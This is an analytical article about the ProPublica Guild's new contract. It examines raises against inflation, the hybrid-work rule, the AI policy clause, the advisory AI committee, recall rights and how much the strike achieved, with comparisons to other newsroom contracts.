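The union also won terms that had played little part in its public campaign. ProPublica can require members to come into the office at most two days a week, although it may raise that to three in September 2029. The contract also locks in health insurance that the union said would save members with dependents thousands of dollars a year. The union did not say what it was comparing the plan with. A saving of $3,000, for example, would equal 3.3% of a $90,000 salary.

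### Does the contract ban AI layoffs?

The announcement lists highlights, so the contract may include terms it doesn't mention. The union did not mention arbitration or ordinary severance either, which most newsroom contracts cover.

If the ProPublica Guild had won a layoff ban, though, the union would almost certainly have announced it ahead of a committee. Members had gone on strike for a ban, and the same New York local had publicized a similar clause at The New Republic, where AI "cannot be used in layoffs," according to MediaPost's *'The New Republic' Staff Approves 3-Year Contract*. When journalists at the South Florida Sun Sentinel ratified their first contract, CWA announced a guarantee that no member would lose their job due to AI.

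The evidence that the contract has no seniority rule is a little weaker, because the union might have left such a rule out of its announcement as less exciting. But the union had complained in March about not having one, and the job security section of its July list covers only just cause and recall. A strong seniority rule would belong in that section. The contract could still have a weak one, such as a tiebreaker between equally qualified employees.

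Whether the contract includes extra severance for AI layoffs is harder to guess. It may, because management offered the severance in the spring as an alternative to the ban. The union would have had little reason to publicize it, since that would have drawn attention to the ban it did not get.

The Sun Sentinel guarantee makes ProPublica's apparent refusal look more cautious. The Florida paper belongs to Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund known for cutting newsroom jobs, while ProPublica has never had layoffs. However, the Sun Sentinel contract lasts only two years, half as long as ProPublica's, so Alden had to make a promise about AI for less time than ProPublica would have.

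The hybrid-work clause lets ProPublica's managers change the rule about three years into the contract. They could also have limited their risk by asking for a similar option to end a ban on AI layoffs from September 2029. Neither side has said whether they discussed this.

### What are the raises worth?

A 13% raise over four years is about 3.1% a year, compounded, and a 24% raise is about 5.5%. This assumes that the union's figures are for the total rise in pay. If the union instead added up four annual raises, 13% would mean 3.25% a year, and pay would grow by 13.6% over the four years.

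US consumer prices rose by 3.4% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025, an average of 3.0% a year. If that pace continued, a member at the bottom of the range would barely keep up with prices. The next table shows how much more or less a member's salary would buy by the end of the contract.

| Average inflation, 2026–2030 | Change with a 13% raise | Change with a 24% raise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | +4.4% | +14.6% |
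| 3% a year | +0.4% | +10.2% |
| 4% a year | −3.4% | +6.0% |

The union had asked for raises that kept up with the cost of living. The largest raises will do that unless inflation is very high, but the smallest could fall behind if inflation rises even modestly. The union did not say how many members get each raise. If only the 15% of members with individual raises got 24% and everyone else got 13%, the average would be 14.7%, or about 3.5% a year, but the true average could be well above this.

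The timing of the raises also affects how much members earn over the contract. A member who starts on $80,000 and gets four equal annual raises, the first immediately, would earn about $346,000 in total. If the whole 13% came at the start, the member would earn about $362,000 and finish on the same salary.

These calculations also leave out any purchasing power that members lost during negotiations. Prices rose by about 5.7% over 2024 and 2025, so someone who got no raise in those years would need nearly half of a 13% increase to make up the loss. Employers generally have to continue established annual raises during talks, so many members may have received raises, but neither side has published the figures.

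The bottom of the range looks low compared with raises in other contracts. Staff at The New Republic got 19.97% over three years, or 6.3% a year. ProPublica's managers cited The Atlantic's contract as a model for some of their proposals. Raises under that contract averaged 17% over three years, according to The NewsGuild's *NewsGuild of New York reaches contract deal with the Atlantic*. That is 5.4% a year, close to the most anyone at ProPublica will get. ProPublica said its salaries were already higher than those at many other news organizations, which may explain part of the difference.

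The salary floors support that claim. ProPublica's start at $75,000, compared with $62,000 at The Texas Tribune and $68,500 at Forbes, where The NewsGuild announced a first contract a month later. But a floor helps only members who were earning less than that, and the union did not say how many were.

About 15% of the unit, or 22 or 23 people, will also receive individual raises. They include local reporters and business staff, whose lower pay had been a complaint throughout the dispute. Targeted raises are needed to narrow the gap because giving everyone the same percentage widens it in dollars. For example, if a local reporter earning $80,000 and a national reporter earning $110,000 both got 13%, the gap between them would grow from $30,000 to $33,900. If the local reporter got 24% and the national reporter still got 13%, the gap would shrink to $25,100.

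### What can the AI policy clause do?

The contract requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy that commits it to transparency and to "human involvement in the implementation of any AI tools." Its March policy already promised disclosure and human review, so the main change is that managers can no longer drop those commitments at will. If they abolished the policy in 2028, the union could file a grievance and presumably take it to arbitration.

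Management seems to have kept control over the details of the policy. ProPublica currently tells readers when AI plays "a meaningful role" in reporting a story. If managers limited this disclosure to stories that AI had mostly written, readers would learn much less. But an arbitrator might well allow the change, because the policy would still contain a commitment to transparency. The union would have a far better case if managers removed the disclosure rule altogether.

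By contrast, the Denver Newspaper Guild (2025) negotiated a contract at The Salt Lake Tribune that includes the paper's AI policy as an appendix. An employer usually needs the union's consent to change an appendix, like the rest of a contract, unless the text allows revisions. A union has less control over the wording when the contract only requires the employer to keep a policy.

It is also unclear from the union's summary whether an arbitrator could rule on a single breach. If an editor published an AI-assisted story without the disclosure the policy required, management could argue that it had still "maintained" the policy and that the mistake was an editorial matter. The union could reply that an employer that ignores its policy is not maintaining it. The union's reading seems better, because a duty to keep rules that nobody has to follow would be pointless, and arbitrators try to avoid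 readings that make a clause meaningless.

The phrase about human involvement could cause more trouble. ProPublica has explored using AI to sort tips from the public. If an editor chose the categories, tested the system and then let it discard tips no person had read, a human would have been involved in implementing the tool. But a source whose tip was discarded would hardly think a human had been involved in that decision. If the contract uses the same words as the summary, each side could defend its reading.

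### Does the AI committee decide or advise?

The union said its members would "have a say in issues related to technology" through the committee. This more likely means a right to discuss new tools than a vote on them. Management had rejected continued bargaining over AI and did not want a contract to freeze editorial decisions, so it would have had little reason to give a committee a veto.

Even an advisory committee could be useful. Members from the engagement team could point out how often the tip-sorting system misfiled serious tips, and managers might change their plans. But if managers heard the objections and went ahead anyway, the union would probably have no grievance.

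A committee that made decisions would need rules for appointing members and breaking ties. If it had three managers and three union members, for example, a tied vote could either block a tool or send the question to the editor in chief. In the second case, management would still make the final decision.

The committee also needs to hear about a tool early enough to influence it, and the union did not announce any notice period. VTDigger, the Vermont nonprofit, agreed to stronger terms in the spring of 2026. Its AI committee only recommends policies, but the contract requires 60 days' notice of AI systems that affect employment terms, allows bargaining over their effects and provides extra severance for AI layoffs, according to a summary of Nieman Lab's *Amid internal uncertainty, the VTDigger's new union contract guarantees journalists' input*. Writers can also withhold their bylines and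 raise ethical objections to using AI in their work, according to CWA's *NewsGuild Members Strike Contract Gold at VTDigger*.

VTDigger accepted such terms despite losing money since 2022, so tight finances do not necessarily prevent a nonprofit from doing so. The terms also do not ban layoffs, so ProPublica could have agreed to notice and bargaining over effects without promising to keep anyone's job. Its managers may have worried, though, about having to negotiate over every small tool.

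The Guild may still have a right under federal law to bargain over the effects of a new tool. Management could argue that the union gave up its right to bargain further over AI when it accepted a policy and a committee. That argument would be hard to win under the NLRB's current rule on waivers, unless the contract gave management explicit rights over technology.

### What happens to a member whose work AI takes over?

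Just cause protects copy editors from some ways of losing their job. If managers fired an editor for working more slowly than an AI tool, they would have to prove that the editor had failed to meet a reasonable standard, and being slower than software would not normally be enough. An arbitrator would probably ask whether the editor knew about the standard, had a fair chance to improve and was treated the same as colleagues.

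If managers eliminated the job instead, just cause would probably not help, because ProPublica would not have to show that the copy editor had done anything wrong. Without a seniority rule, managers might also have more freedom to choose whom to lay off, and could favor those who adopted the new tools fastest.

The editor would then go on the recall list for 14 months, two months longer than at Forbes. Recall works best when a newsroom cuts jobs in a bad year and rehires when donations recover. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the old job may never reopen, and the editor might reach the end of the 14 months without a suitable vacancy.

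Recall does make it harder to disguise a firing as a layoff. A manager who wanted to avoid proving just cause could claim that a troublesome employee's job was no longer necessary, but that employee would have priority if ProPublica refilled the job within 14 months. Recall could also help the editor if ProPublica created a new job supervising the AI tool. The editor's chances would depend on how the contract defines a suitable opening and whether ProPublica has to provide training, which the union's summary does not cover.

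The union had sought a right for members to decline to use a tool. Just cause partly substitutes for that right, because an arbitrator could reduce a harsh punishment, such as dismissal for a first refusal. But even a reporter who refused because of a well-founded worry about accuracy could face a warning.

### How much did the strike achieve?

Members ratified the contract 114 days after their 24-hour walkout, following more than two years of talks without a deal. Given the timing, the strike may have helped, particularly since the bargaining committee could still call four more strike days. The union credited a wider campaign that also included a petition, letters from supporters and recorded testimonials from members.

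The clearest change in management's position was on AI. At the end of April, Tyson Evans told CJR that management still did not want AI guarantees in the contract. Three months later, the contract required ProPublica to maintain an AI policy and set up a committee. Pressure from the strike may have produced that concession, but it was fairly easy for management to make, since ProPublica already had the policy.

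The strike deserves less credit for the just-cause protection. A company spokesperson's comments to Poynter suggest that management had already accepted some version of the principle by the day of the walkout, though the strike may have helped the union get stronger wording.

Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the strike added to pay, because neither side has published management's last offer before April 8. If that offer was a 12% minimum raise and the final minimum was 13%, a member earning $90,000 would have gained an extra $900 a year by the end of the contract and lost about $350 for one unpaid day. If the offer was already 13%, the strike added nothing to the minimum raise, though it could still have increased individual raises.

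The two sides may also have reached agreement because the union gave way. On the day of the strike, The NewsGuild complained that management had rejected any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI, and the July announcement mentions no such restriction. If the union dropped that demand between April and July, the concession may have helped settle the contract as much as the strike did.

The union probably also gave up its ability to strike again for the next four years, as unions usually do when they sign a contract. If ProPublica started replacing staff with AI in 2028, the Guild could raise this in the committee, file grievances and demand whatever bargaining federal law still allowed, but it would probably have to wait until 2030 to strike for a ban.
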